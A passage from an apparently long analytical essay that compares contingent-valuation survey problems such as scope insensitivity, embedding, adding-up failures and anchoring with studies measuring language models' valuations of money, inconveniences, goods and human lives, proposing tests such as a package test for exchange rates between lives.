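The slope a is therefore k/s, and the height b is (ln v)/s. When we put these into the formula for the exchange rate, s cancels:

Nᵢ/Nⱼ = (vⱼ/vᵢ)^(1/k).

More noise shrinks the slope and the gap between the curves by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the exchange rate. A weaker response to quantity shrinks only the slope, which raises the rate. If the model values saving one person in J 1.65 times as much as saving one in I, the rate is 1.65 to 1 when k is 1, but 7.4 to 1 when k is 0.25.

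The second figure correctly describes the model's choices, since the model would be indifferent between saving about seven people in I and one in J. But that doesn't mean the model values a person in J seven times as highly. The ratio is still 1.65 when one person in I is compared with one in J. The rate is large because adding people in I raises the total so little.

Forced choices alone can't separate these possibilities. They can reveal k/s and (ln v)/s, but not k, so evaluators need other evidence to find the scope elasticity. Lotteries might help, because they let evaluators compare the value of saving extra people with the value of an extra chance of saving people. The lottery results of Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models value a lottery by averaging the utilities of its outcomes, rather than the exponentials of those utilities. On that reading, models really do value 1,000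 lives only slightly more than 500. But the published examples involve outcomes such as sums of money and elections, not varying numbers of lives.

### When the slopes differ

When two countries have different slopes, the exchange rate between their lives changes with the number of lives. If the utility gap for a single life is still 0.5, and the slopes are 0.5 for I and 0.4 for J, then one life in J equals 2.7 in I. The rate falls to 1.7 to 1 for 10 lives in J, 1.1 to 1 for 100, and 0.7 to 1 for 1,000. The curves cross at 148 lives, so the model prefers to save people in J below that number and the same number of people in I above it.

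A difference of 0.1 between the slopes therefore reverses the ranking of the two countries. Readers couldn't see this from a single published rate, or from a ranking of countries that doesn't give the number of lives.

### Models that see one amount at a time

The closest thing to a comparison of external and internal tests on language models is *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026). Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They then fitted curves in which rating strength is proportional to the amount raised to a power. That power is the rating's scope elasticity.

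When nine models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. Even small sums often got nearly the strongest possible rating. Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts in two other ways. In separate prompts, their exponents were between 0.16 and 0.20, so a tenfold increase in money made the rating about one and a half times as strong. When the models could see their earlier ratings, the exponents rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. When they rated all the amounts in one prompt, the exponents reached 0.87 to 0.98, and a tenfold increase made the rating seven to ten times as strong. The same pattern appeared when the outcomes were changes in share prices.

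This is a striking difference, but some of it may come from the rating scale. A model shown only £5 isn't told that £12 is the largest sum in the experiment, so it has no good basis for choosing how much of the scale to leave for larger sums. People who have to invent a dollar value for birds have a similar problem.

The models also chose between gambles and sure sums, with both options in view. Five of the nine accepted the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it had the lower. Their ratings of how outcomes would feel did not reliably explain these choices better than the amounts of money did. A weak response to isolated amounts therefore doesn't always carry over to choices, and good performance in a forced choice can't show how a model will respond to one case at a time.

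Alexander and Kling also used separate prompts, and the two newest models they tested passed the tests of direction. But the estimates for a region 25 times larger than the home watershed imply low scope elasticities, between −0.04 and 0.12, although a household may reasonably care less about distant water.

### The price of an inconvenience

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, varied both the payment and the quantity. They told six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to make decisions for a user who could earn money by waiting longer for an appointment, walking to a different location, waiting longer for food or accepting an electric shock. Each prompt gave one payment and one amount of inconvenience, and the model had to answer "Yes" or "No". The researchers repeated each question five times and drew heatmaps of how often the models accepted at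 each amount of inconvenience and each payment, from €0.10 to €1,000. They defined the price of an inconvenience as the payment at which a model would accept half the time.

Most of the heatmaps have a sharp boundary between refusal and acceptance. If a model responds to quantity, that boundary should rise as the inconvenience grows, but in several cases it barely did. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 accepted about €1 for any shock below roughly two thirds of the user's pain tolerance, so a mild shock and a fairly severe one had nearly the same price.

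A model can put a low price on waiting and still respond to the length of the wait. Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash both accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. Llama's price for a single hour was €0.96, so the extra four hours added almost nothing. Gemini's price for one hour was €0.20, so €1 for five hours is roughly proportional. Gemini may have badly undervalued the user's time, but on these approximate figures its price rose with the length of the wait.

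In other results, the valuations did not even move in the right direction. Every model, in at least one scenario, was reluctant to accept money for no inconvenience, and some refused €1,000 to wait zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. People have similar doubts about a plan to save every horse farm. These suspicions are a reason not to count every reversal as indifference to quantity.

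Some models also tended to refuse payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting slightly different sums. This makes one of the oddest results harder to interpret. Mixtral 8x22B would send the user on a 5-kilometre walk for €2.84, but refused €1,000 for 10 kilometres. Either the extra distance raised its price enormously or it refused because the sum was a round number. The researchers estimated prices with a logistic curve, which assumes that acceptance rises steadily with payment. Such a curve would smooth over these refusals, which are visible only in the heatmaps.

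When the models could reason before answering questions about the wait, the refusals at zero minutes became much rarer or disappeared, and all six lowered their price for an hour. The boundaries also became noisier. Prices depended heavily on language too. Llama's was €0.96 in English and more than €1,000 in Chinese. These models are now well behind the best available, so their prices are weak evidence about current assistants. The method is still useful because it tests many quantities separately, without assuming how responses change with quantity.

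### Tests that involve lives

There is less evidence about lives, and it comes mostly from prompts that show both of the numbers being compared. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how much more willing models became to sacrifice some people as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost increased. Whether the dilemma was presented as text or as an image, LLaVA-v1.6-34B barely responded to the ratio and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded strongly.

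A flat response here could come from a firm rule against sacrificing anyone rather than from insensitivity to the numbers. The analysis also gave the same score to sacrificing one person to save two and sacrificing two to save four, so it tested whether models' responses change with the ratio of people saved to people sacrificed, but not whether they change with the total number of people involved.

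*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) rewarded success in a writing task with outcomes that came in quantities, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a named country. Models wrote no better when they could save 1,000 people than when no outcome was at stake. But the experiment can't show how models weigh 1,000 lives against 10, because it measured effort, which didn't increase with other highly valued outcomes either.

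No published study appears to have run an external scope test on the utilities that language models assign to human lives. In such a test, evaluators would have a model value saving 10, 100 or 1,000 people in separate prompts, on a scale with a meaningful zero, then compare the slope of its answers with the slope from forced choices. Without this test, they can't tell whether GPT-4o's rate of 10 to 1 reflects a large difference in how it values two people, or a mild preference combined with a weak response to the number of people saved.

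## Do the values of parts and wholes agree?

Another way to learn how a model weighs the lives of people in two countries against each other is to offer it a package that saves some people in each. The value of a package should be consistent with the values of its parts, but in surveys of people it often isn't. This problem is called embedding.

### The Vancouver survey

*Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992) reported the best-known case, a telephone survey of people in and around Vancouver. The survey split respondents into three groups, according to *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation* (Bishop, 2018). The first group valued a long list of environmental services, including wilderness, wildlife, parks, clean air, clean water, waste disposal and disaster preparedness. It then said how much of the total should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that share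 should go to rescue equipment and staff. The second group started with disaster preparedness, and the third valued only the rescue equipment and staff.

| Average value of | Group starting with the full list | Group starting with disaster preparedness | Group asked only about rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

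People who heard only about rescue equipment and staff offered nearly as much for them as others offered for the whole list, and the medians did not differ significantly. People who had started with the list offered only $14 for the same equipment and staff, about a ninth of what those who heard only about rescue offered. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that respondents were buying moral satisfaction. If a person gets the same satisfaction from supporting any good cause, how much the cause includes makes little difference. The Arrow–Solow panel called embedding "perhaps the most important internal argument against the reliability" of contingent valuation.

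Nickerson (1995) pointed out in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?* that the study contains two different embedding effects. The similar sums along the table's diagonal show a failure to respond to scope. The fall from $123 to $14 is a change in the value of one good, and economists had several innocent explanations for it.

Goods can substitute for each other, so having one makes another less valuable. Income is limited, and a household that has already paid for clean air and water has less left for rescue equipment. The descriptions were also vague, so someone who hears only about rescue work may imagine a large improvement, while someone who has just heard a long list may imagine a modest one. The two people would then be valuing different things. And the $14 was a share of an earlier total, not an answer to a separate question about what rescue equipment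 is worth.

These explanations work less well for the diagonal. If rescue equipment and staff are worth $123, all the other services on the list add only $13. Yet ambulances are no substitute for clean water, and $136 is a small part of most household incomes. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments on embedding and related effects. The results generally did not fit two other explanations, that people keep a fixed mental budget for good causes or that they get a warm glow from taking part. Baron and Greene favoured prominence, the tendency to give too much weight to whichever attribute seems most important.

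Bishop also doubts that moral satisfaction explains embedding effects, because they appear with private goods and in real transactions, where people are unlikely to feel virtuous for paying.

### The adding-up condition

Economic theory doesn't require the values people place on two goods separately to add up to the value of having both. Suppose a household would pay $40 to clean up either of two nearby lakes. Once one lake is clean, the household might pay only $15 to clean up the other. Cleaning up both is then worth $55 to the household, less than the $80 total of the separate values.

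The value of the package should equal the value of one good plus the value of the other once the household has the first:

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B given A).

To see why, let v(0, 0, y) be the utility of a household that has neither good and an income of y, and replace a 0 with a 1 when it gets a good. WTP(A) is the payment that makes up for getting A:

v(1, 0, y − WTP(A)) = v(0, 0, y).

Now start from the left-hand side, where the household has A and has paid for it. WTP(B given A) is the further payment that makes up for getting B:

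v(1, 1, y − WTP(A) − WTP(B given A)) = v(1, 0, y − WTP(A)).

The right-hand side equals v(0, 0, y), so after making both payments, the household is exactly as well off with both goods as it was with neither. The sum of the two payments is therefore, by definition, the WTP for the package. WTP(B given A) already accounts for substitution and limited income, so neither can explain a failure.

In practice, it is difficult to make respondents who value B understand that they already have A and have already paid for it. In 1996, the economist Peter Diamond suggested a way to do this, using two surveys about partial and complete clean-ups of a river basin in Montana. A third survey would tell respondents that the government had committed to the partial clean-up and its costs, and then ask what they would pay to make it complete.

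### The dispute over four river and lake improvements

In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) ran a test of this kind on the survey by Chapman and colleagues, whose scope effect they had criticised as too weak. They split the survey's package of water-quality improvements into four increments and had different groups of respondents value the whole package and each increment. The values of the increments added up to $610, but the value of the whole package was only $201. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that either the survey had failed to elicit truthful answers or people's true preferences do not fit standard theory.

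In *A Comment on “An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality”*, Whitehead (2017) argued that the survey had not properly described the earlier increments and their cost to the respondent. If people valued each increment as though it stood alone, theory predicts that the sum would be larger than the value of the whole. He also thought the data were too poor for the test. Only 172 people valued the whole package, and a larger share said they would pay $80 (69 per cent) than $45 (61 per cent). When he estimated WTP in three other ways, the gap between the parts and the whole was statistically significant in only one.

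Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2020), in *Reply to Whitehead*, listed 12 alleged mistakes. They said they had told respondents about the increments already in place, and had tested for income effects and found them too small to matter. One of Whitehead's passing results depended on adding medians, though the sum of medians is not generally the median of a sum. Another assumed that many people would place a negative value on cleaner water. They also found that 12 of 15 data sets from Whitehead's own work were untidy in the same way as theirs.

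In *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024), Whitehead admitted one statistical error but stood by his conclusion. Using a method that allows for asymmetric uncertainty, he put the value of the whole package between $234 and $2,062. That range includes $1,114, his estimate for the sum of the parts. He also complained that BP had paid for the critics' research after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

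With a range that wide, the survey can't detect even a large failure on Whitehead's method, so it can't show that the values add up. The original method detects a failure from the same answers, so the result depends on the choice of statistical model. Bishop and Boyle (2021), in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies*, accept that the adding-up condition follows from standard theory but see practical problems in using it to judge surveys. Whitehead notes that the condition has been hard to satisfy even in laboratory experiments with ordinary market goods.

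### Two ways to ask a model for the same number

Several of these problems are easier to avoid with language models. An evaluator can ask one model hundreds of separate questions, repeat each one, and state every price exactly. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did this for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They gave models a short description of a user's preferences, such as wanting a low fare even if the flight is less convenient, and had them estimate dollar values for that user.

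The test makes one assumption about money, that the utility of an offer is the item's value minus its price, or U(x) − p for an item x that costs p. Economists call such a utility function quasi-linear. It implies that a dollar matters equally however much the user has already spent, which is reasonable for small differences in price but less so for very large ones. The test makes no assumption about how a flight's value depends on its length or airline, so each item could have any value.

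They asked two kinds of question. An item query asks for the most the user would pay for one item, which should be U(x), since an item bought at that price leaves the user no better or worse off. An offer-pair query describes two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent. If the offers are x at price p and y at price q, the answer r should satisfy

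U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p,

so that

r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

A positive answer means the second offer is better and could cost more, while a negative answer means it would have to cost less.

The path test, which Ford and colleagues call P1, resembles the adding-up test for surveys. It breaks the difference between two offers into steps. Suppose a model estimates that the price of flight B could rise by $50 before the user became indifferent between it and flight A. It also estimates that an intermediate flight M is $30 better than A, and that B is $35 better than M. The two steps add up to $65, which is $15 more than the direct estimate.

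The cross-format test, P2, compares the model's answers to the two kinds of question. Suppose the model answers that the user would pay up to $320 for a flight that costs $200, and up to $390 for a shorter one that costs $300. The first flight leaves the user $120 ahead and the second $90 ahead, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to match the first. If the model answers an offer-pair query by taking only $5 off the second price, the two answers differ by $25, or 10 per cent of the average price, though both still imply choosing the first flight. If it answers that the second flight could cost $20 more, the two answers imply different choices of flight.

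### What the audit found

The researchers wrote three user descriptions for each of the three domains and prepared 300 questions, 240 about pairs of offers and 60 about single items. They asked six models each question 15 times in separate prompts, which gave 4,500 answers per model. They had tried several wordings in a pilot and chose one because it produced clear signs and readable numbers, not because it made the answers more consistent.

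Besides the local tests, the team tested all the answers for each domain and user description together. They found the item values that best reproduced the average answers, then measured the remaining error. Random variation would produce some error even in a consistent model. To estimate how much, the team simulated answers by adding the variation seen in the model's real answers to the best-fitting values, then refitted the values, repeating this 2,000 times. They rejected consistency when the real error was larger than nearly all the simulated errors, using a strict threshold to allow for nine tests per model.

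Every model failed at least four of the nine tests, and five failed all nine. In the table, a P1 or P2 failure means the 95 per cent confidence interval for the disagreement excludes zero. A reversal is a P2 comparison in which the two formats favour opposite offers and sampling error is an unlikely explanation.

| Model | Joint tests failed | P1 failures | P2 failures | P2 reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
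| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 9 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 of 9 | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 9 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 of 9 | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 9 | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 of 9 | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The number of failures is a poor guide to which model is more consistent, because noisy answers can hide a disagreement. The size of the error matters more. Qwen looks the most consistent by number of failures, since it fails P1 barely more often than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Yet only Claude Opus 4.8 failed the test for the apartment hunter who cared most about rent, even though the best-fitting values missed its average answers by $28 and Qwen's by $67.

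The error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the average price for flights and apartments, but 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. The hotel questions paired rooms rated from half a star to five stars with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, so some offers were absurd. At such prices, a user's budget might affect the answers in a way that the quasi-linear assumption rules out. Ford and colleagues warn against comparing the domains directly, because the questions connected the items differently. Budgets are a less convincing explanation for flights, where the two formats still disagreed significantly in most comparisons for five of the six models.

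A smaller experiment divided four simple changes, in floor area or travel time, into smaller and smaller steps. For every model, the value reached in 16 steps was further from the direct answer than the value reached in two. GPT-5.5's average error grew from 5.8 to 11.6 per cent of the price, and GPT-OSS 120B's from 8.3 to 36.2 per cent. The experiment covered only four changes, so this is tentative evidence that small errors accumulate when a model values a change piece by piece.

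### Whose values, and compared with whom?

The reversals matter most for rankings, and they were much rarer than the failures. Even in the least consistent model, the two formats clearly favoured opposite offers in only one comparison in eight. A shopping assistant that only has to pick the better flight could often use either format. But a system that calculates how much more the user should pay would get a different amount from each format, and asking more times would not remove the difference.

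The audit's implications for a model's own values are less clear, because the models were estimating the values of an imaginary user. The descriptions they worked from were vague. One traveller would pay "somewhat more" for a shorter flight, which could mean $20 an hour or $60. A model that has to choose a figure may choose one when it sees a single item and another when it sees two offers, much as an irrelevant number influenced people's first answers in the experiments of Ariely and colleagues. A model with firm values of its own might not have this problem, so the audit can't rule out that models have consistent values of their own.

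Ford and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. People might fail the same tests at least as often. A human baseline would matter more for a model that imitates shoppers than for one that advises them.

### A package test for lives

Evaluators could put a similar test to the utilities behind exchange rates between lives. Suppose a model is indifferent between saving 10 people in country I and saving one in country J. If it really gives a person in J ten times the weight, its indifference should survive when the same 50 people in I are added to both sides. It should then choose evenly between these two outcomes:

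- saving one person in J and 50 people in I
- saving 60 people in I.

This version needs no zero point or unit of utility, because it relies only on finding where the model is indifferent. It could also help show whether a large exchange rate comes from a large difference in how a model values two people or from a weak response to quantity, which choices between single countries don't settle.

Imagine a model that values saving N people in a country at vN^0.25, where v is the value of saving one person there, and adds up the values for the two countries. A rate of 10 to 1 then requires v to be only 10^0.25, or about 1.8, times as large in J. Setting v to 1 for country I, the mixed package is worth

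1.8 + 50^0.25 ≈ 1.8 + 2.7 = 4.4,

allowing for rounding, while saving 60 people in I is worth only 60^0.25, or about 2.8. The model would strongly prefer the mixed package. Evaluators would have to offer it about 390 people in I, not 60, to make it indifferent. An answer near 60 would support the claim that the model gives each person in J ten times the weight, and an answer in the hundreds would suggest a mild preference for J combined with neglect of numbers. A model might also favour the mixed package simply because it helps both countries, so evaluators would need to repeat the test with several pairs of countries and different numbers of people.

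They could begin with an easier check. Saving one person in J and one in I should never rank below saving the person in J alone. A model that averages the values of the two people instead of adding them could fail this check if it assigns a lower value to people in I. Models could plausibly fail, since two of the models Alexander and Kling tested often put a lower value on a whole region than on the watershed inside it.

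The closest counterpart to the survey economists' test is harder to run. Suppose saving ten people in country I adds 1.2 units of utility compared with saving nobody, and saving ten in both I and J adds 1.9. Saving the ten in J should then add 0.7 once those in I are safe. Evaluators can't check this by subtracting one fitted utility from another, because differences on a single scale always add up. They would have to tell the model that the people in I are already safe and separately measure the gain from saving those in J. Lotteries could supply the scale if the model's choices follow expected utility, but the errors of around 0.3 that Mazeika and colleagues found would be large compared with a gain of 0.7. The prompt would also have to state what happens to everyone the model doesn't save, which their question leaves unclear.

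No one appears to have published a package test of the values that models assign to lives. The usual coherence checks would not reveal a failure, because a model can rank single outcomes consistently while valuing combinations of them in a way that no sum of their parts would predict. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, utilities fitted to seven models predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and the choices passed checks for transitivity, but the held-out questions had the same form as those used to fit the utilities.

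## Do the amounts offered pull the answer?

A test with packages of lives has to put numbers in the prompt, and a referendum has to state a cost. If these numbers strongly anchor the answers, the survey partly measures which numbers its designers chose.

### How one amount changes the next answer

*Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods* (Green, Jacowitz and colleagues, 1998) reports a test for anchoring in questions about public goods and questions of fact. As Kahneman and colleagues describe the design, visitors to a San Francisco science museum said what they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills and to cut car accidents in California by 20 per cent. They also estimated three facts, such as the height of California's tallest redwood. One group just gave its answers. Five other groups first judged whether each answer was above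 or below a given figure, which the researchers took from the spread of the first group's answers.

The average offer for the seabirds was $20 among people who had first considered $5 and $143 among those who had first considered $400. Estimates of the redwood's height averaged 282 feet after a question about 180 feet and 844 feet after one about 1,200 feet.

The amounts offered also affected the yes-or-no answers. Across the five questions, 4 per cent of the first group named a figure above the highest amount, but 22 per cent of the people asked about that amount said the answer was higher. For the two public goods, the average value inferred from yes-or-no answers was about four times the average of the open-ended answers. The ratio was 2.2 when calculated with a method that makes fewer statistical assumptions.

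Green and colleagues attributed the gap to anchoring rather than to the different incentives each format creates, which economists had often used to explain such gaps. Their reason was that the factual questions showed a similar gap, and nobody gains by misstating the height of a redwood.

Hanemann and Krosnick (2006), in *Testing and Calibrating the Measurement of Nonmarket Values for Oil Spills*, reanalysed the data and disagreed that yes-or-no questions inflate values. Two standard ways of calculating the average give very different results when the amounts offered are far apart. With the method they considered more defensible, the yes-or-no answers gave an average value for the seabirds of between $18 and $85, depending on which amounts they included, compared with $64 from the open-ended answers. This weakens the claim of a fourfold gap, but doesn't affect the rise from $20 to $143,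 which comes directly from the figures people named.

### When a second amount follows the first

Many surveys, including Alaska's, ask each respondent to vote again at a second amount. If both votes reflect the same value, the second vote narrows the range in which the respondent's WTP can lie. *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* found that the values implied by the two votes are highly correlated but not identical.

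Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, proposed that the first amount shifts the value behind the second vote:

revised WTP = (1 − γ) × WTP + γ × first amount.

Here γ is the strength of the pull, from 0 for none to 1 for a respondent who simply adopts the first amount.

Suppose a household would pay at most $40 for cleaner water, and γ is 0.3. If the first amount is $100, the household votes no, and its revised WTP is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = $58. It then votes yes at $50, so the researcher concludes that its WTP is between $50 and $100. If the first amount is $10 instead, the household votes yes, and its revised WTP is $31. It then votes no at $35, so the researcher concludes that its WTP is between $10 and $35. The two ranges don't overlap, and neither contains $40.

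A researcher can estimate γ by varying the first amount at random, then reverse the formula. In the first case, (58 − 0.3 × 100)/0.7 gives the original $40.

Starting-point bias can also change a ranking if the first amount offered differs between goods. A good worth $40 has a revised value of $58 if the first amount is $100, while a good worth $50 has a revised value of $38 if the first amount is $10.

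In *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, Burone and Leitner (2025) measured how much the amounts offered pull the answer. In an online survey, they asked Spanish adults whether they would accept lower consumption in return for perfect health. The first question proposed a cut of 12.5, 25 or 50 per cent, chosen at random, and the second adjusted the cut according to the answer. Respondents then named the largest cut they would accept.

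Among those who started at 12.5 per cent, 46 per cent appeared willing to give up more than a quarter of their consumption, compared with 69 per cent of those who started at 50 per cent. This difference is weak evidence of anchoring, because a respondent who started at 12.5 had to say yes twice to count as willing, while one who started at 50 needed only one yes and had two chances to give it. If everyone had said yes at random 60 per cent of the time, the shares would have been 36 and 84 per cent.

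The open-ended answers are better evidence, and they also rose with the first amount. Burone and Leitner estimated γ between 0.29 and 0.43. The effect of the second amount was not distinguishable from zero. High first amounts had less influence on people with a university education and on those who could clearly imagine the situation.

### Anchoring, yea-saying and price as a signal

When a language model votes on one policy in one prompt, the prompt contains only one amount. The closest human case is in *A model of the anchoring effect in dichotomous choice valuation with follow-up* (Lechner, Rozan and Laisney, 2003), which theorizes that the first amount shifts respondents' willingness to pay (WTP) just before they give their first answer.

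If that shift follows Herriges and Shogren's formula, it has a surprising consequence. At cost t, the respondent compares a revised WTP of (1 − γ)WTP + γt with t itself. The difference is

(1 − γ)(WTP − t),

which always has the same sign as WTP − t. The pull can make a preference weaker but can't reverse it.

Anchoring still changes the vote shares if answers are noisy. In the logit, anchoring replaces α − βt with (1 − γ)(α − βt), assuming the noise stays the same. In the earlier example, α was 3 and β was 0.002, which gave a median of $1,500. If γ is 0.5, yes votes rise from 5 to 18 per cent at $3,000 and fall from 88 to 73 per cent at $500. The median stays at $1,500 because α and β shrink in proportion. The average rises from about $1,520 to $1,700, assuming nobody places a negative value on the policy.

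Yea-saying, a general tendency to answer yes, raises the median. It explains Claude Haiku 4.5's answers better than anchoring does. The model always voted yes at $3,000 but named much lower sums when asked for a figure, and anchoring of this form can't push the yes vote above half when the true value is below the stated cost.

Researchers can test for yea-saying by reversing the question. Hanemann and Krosnick asked some students whether a quantity was greater than a stated number and others whether it was less. On unfamiliar topics, such as the speed of a house cat, they included a number that only 8 per cent of people should have thought too low, judging by earlier open-ended answers. Yet 36 per cent of the first group said yes, the quantity was greater, and 60 per cent of the second said yes, it was less. Yea-saying would push the total of the two shares above 100 per cent, but they added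 up to 96. The students seem to have found high answers more plausible after seeing a high number, although some may have guessed.

People may also treat a price as information about the good. Someone may reason that a $400 plan must do more than a $5 plan, so people shown different amounts would be valuing different goods. Researchers can rule this out by using a number that is obviously unrelated to the good, such as the social security digits in the experiments of Ariely and colleagues.

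### Irrelevant numbers and language models

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tested whether meaningless numbers shifted the answers of six small open models, the largest of which was Llama-2-7B. In a typical prompt, a spinner stopped at 10 or 65. The model had to say whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then guess the actual figure. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the model's average answer from the probability it gave to every answer from 0 to 100 per cent.

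The higher number usually raised the average, though it sometimes lowered Llama-2-7B's. The median rise across models was 7 percentage points. In the 1974 Tversky and Kahneman experiment that inspired the prompts, the median human answer rose 20 points, from 25 to 45. The effect mostly kept the same direction when Valencia-Clavijo replaced 10 and 65 with other pairs 55 points apart. The study used only five questions for each set of numbers, so its estimate of the effect's size is rough.

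*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) used multiple-choice questions, which are closer to the forced choices behind fitted utilities. Four Qwen and Llama models answered 100 factual questions with nine numerical options each. A sentence before each question described a slot machine showing a low or a high number. A control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs. All four models' answers shifted towards the number, and the shift was much larger in Qwen than in Llama.

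We can compare these results with the human ones by dividing the change in the answer by the difference between the two numbers shown. This ratio is γ in Herriges and Shogren's formula.

| Respondents | Question | Approximate pull |
|---|---|---|
| Museum visitors | Value of saving seabirds | 0.31 |
| Museum visitors | Height of the tallest redwood | 0.55 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's participants | African countries in the UN | 0.36 |
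| Valencia-Clavijo's six models | Other groups of countries in the UN | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 factual questions | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 factual questions | 0.09 |

The questions and formats differ too much for a precise comparison, and all of these models are far weaker than current ones. Still, two models of similar size differed by a factor of four, so evaluators can't assume a standard correction for language models. Earlier work cited by Owusu and colleagues found that models resist anchors when they are confident in an answer, even a wrong one. Anchoring may therefore matter most in close comparisons, where a model has no firm preference between two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues' procedure selects these comparisons most often.

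Owusu and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the effect. They ranked the connections between components by their estimated influence on whether the model favoured the correct option or the one that matched the irrelevant number. They then ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked connections unchanged, and replaced the rest with values from the run that included the number. With the best ranking method, keeping far fewer than all the connections was enough to recover most of the models' unanchored behaviour.

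Low and high numbers acted through much the same connections, mostly in the middle and later layers of Qwen and in earlier layers of Llama. The models were choosing between letters, so anchoring isn't limited to questions that ask a model to write a number.

### Haggling and reasoning

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models negotiate with each other over 161 items from online listings. The buyer and seller each had a target price, and in some negotiations the seller was told to open above its target. In one example, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. They settled at $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and at $2,450 when it opened at $2,750.

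The researchers scored each deal from the buyer's side, with 1 for the buyer's target price and 0 for the highest price they treated as acceptable. A high opening offer lowered the score for all four models in the main experiment. The researchers then tested two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, as buyers. The table shows how much each buyer's score fell with and without a warning about the tactic in the prompt.

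| Buyer | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Reasoning helped QwQ but not o1 when there was no warning. When there was a warning, both reasoning models lost significantly less than the ordinary models. Reasoning may therefore help a model discount a number when there is reason to doubt it, without making it discount every number.

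Anchoring isn't the only possible cause of these losses. A high opening offer also suggests that the seller will hold out for more, and a buyer who offers to split the difference will pay more without misjudging what the item is worth. The buyers' satisfaction reports didn't reveal the losses. In 32 of the 50 GPT-4o negotiations examined, the buyer reported more satisfaction after the high opening offer.

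### What a model would pay for a hotel room

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens and colleagues had three models choose between pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel on behalf of a user. Across the 240 pairs, the rooms differed in view, floor, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and access to a club that served breakfast and evening cocktails. Prices ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night.

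The researchers fitted a logit to each model's choices. They had first divided each attribute by its standard deviation σ, so they had to undo this to get a value in money:

WTP = (attribute coefficient/size of price coefficient) × (σ of price/σ of attribute).

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the coefficients were 9.94 for club access and −13.25 for price. The standard deviations were about HK$566 for price and 0.5 for club access, which half the rooms had. Gemini's willingness to pay for club access was therefore (9.94/13.25) × (566/0.5), or about HK$849 a night. The next table compares some of the models' values, in Hong Kong dollars, with estimates from a 2015 study of people.

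| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

These values changed when the prompt described the user's past choices. After three examples in which the user took the more expensive room, WTP for club access rose by a factor of 6.4 in Llama, 8.5 in GPT-4o and 10 in Gemini. Three examples in which the user took the cheaper room generally lowered the values.

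Descriptions of the user had similar effects. When the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room more than 95 per cent of the time, and Gemini always did. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's WTP for club access reached HK$92,562 a night. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so the choices can't support that figure. It was so high because price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices, which made the denominator of the formula very small.

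When the prompt combined the business traveller with three expensive past choices, Gemini preferred higher prices. The researchers suggest that it equated price with comfort, which would mean it took price as a sign of quality.

Most of these shifts aren't clearly anchoring, because past choices are evidence about what the user likes, and a good assistant should use them. However, a single clear example of the user choosing the cheaper room raised nearly all of GPT-4o's values, which is harder to justify. To isolate anchoring, researchers would have to add prices that reveal nothing about the user.

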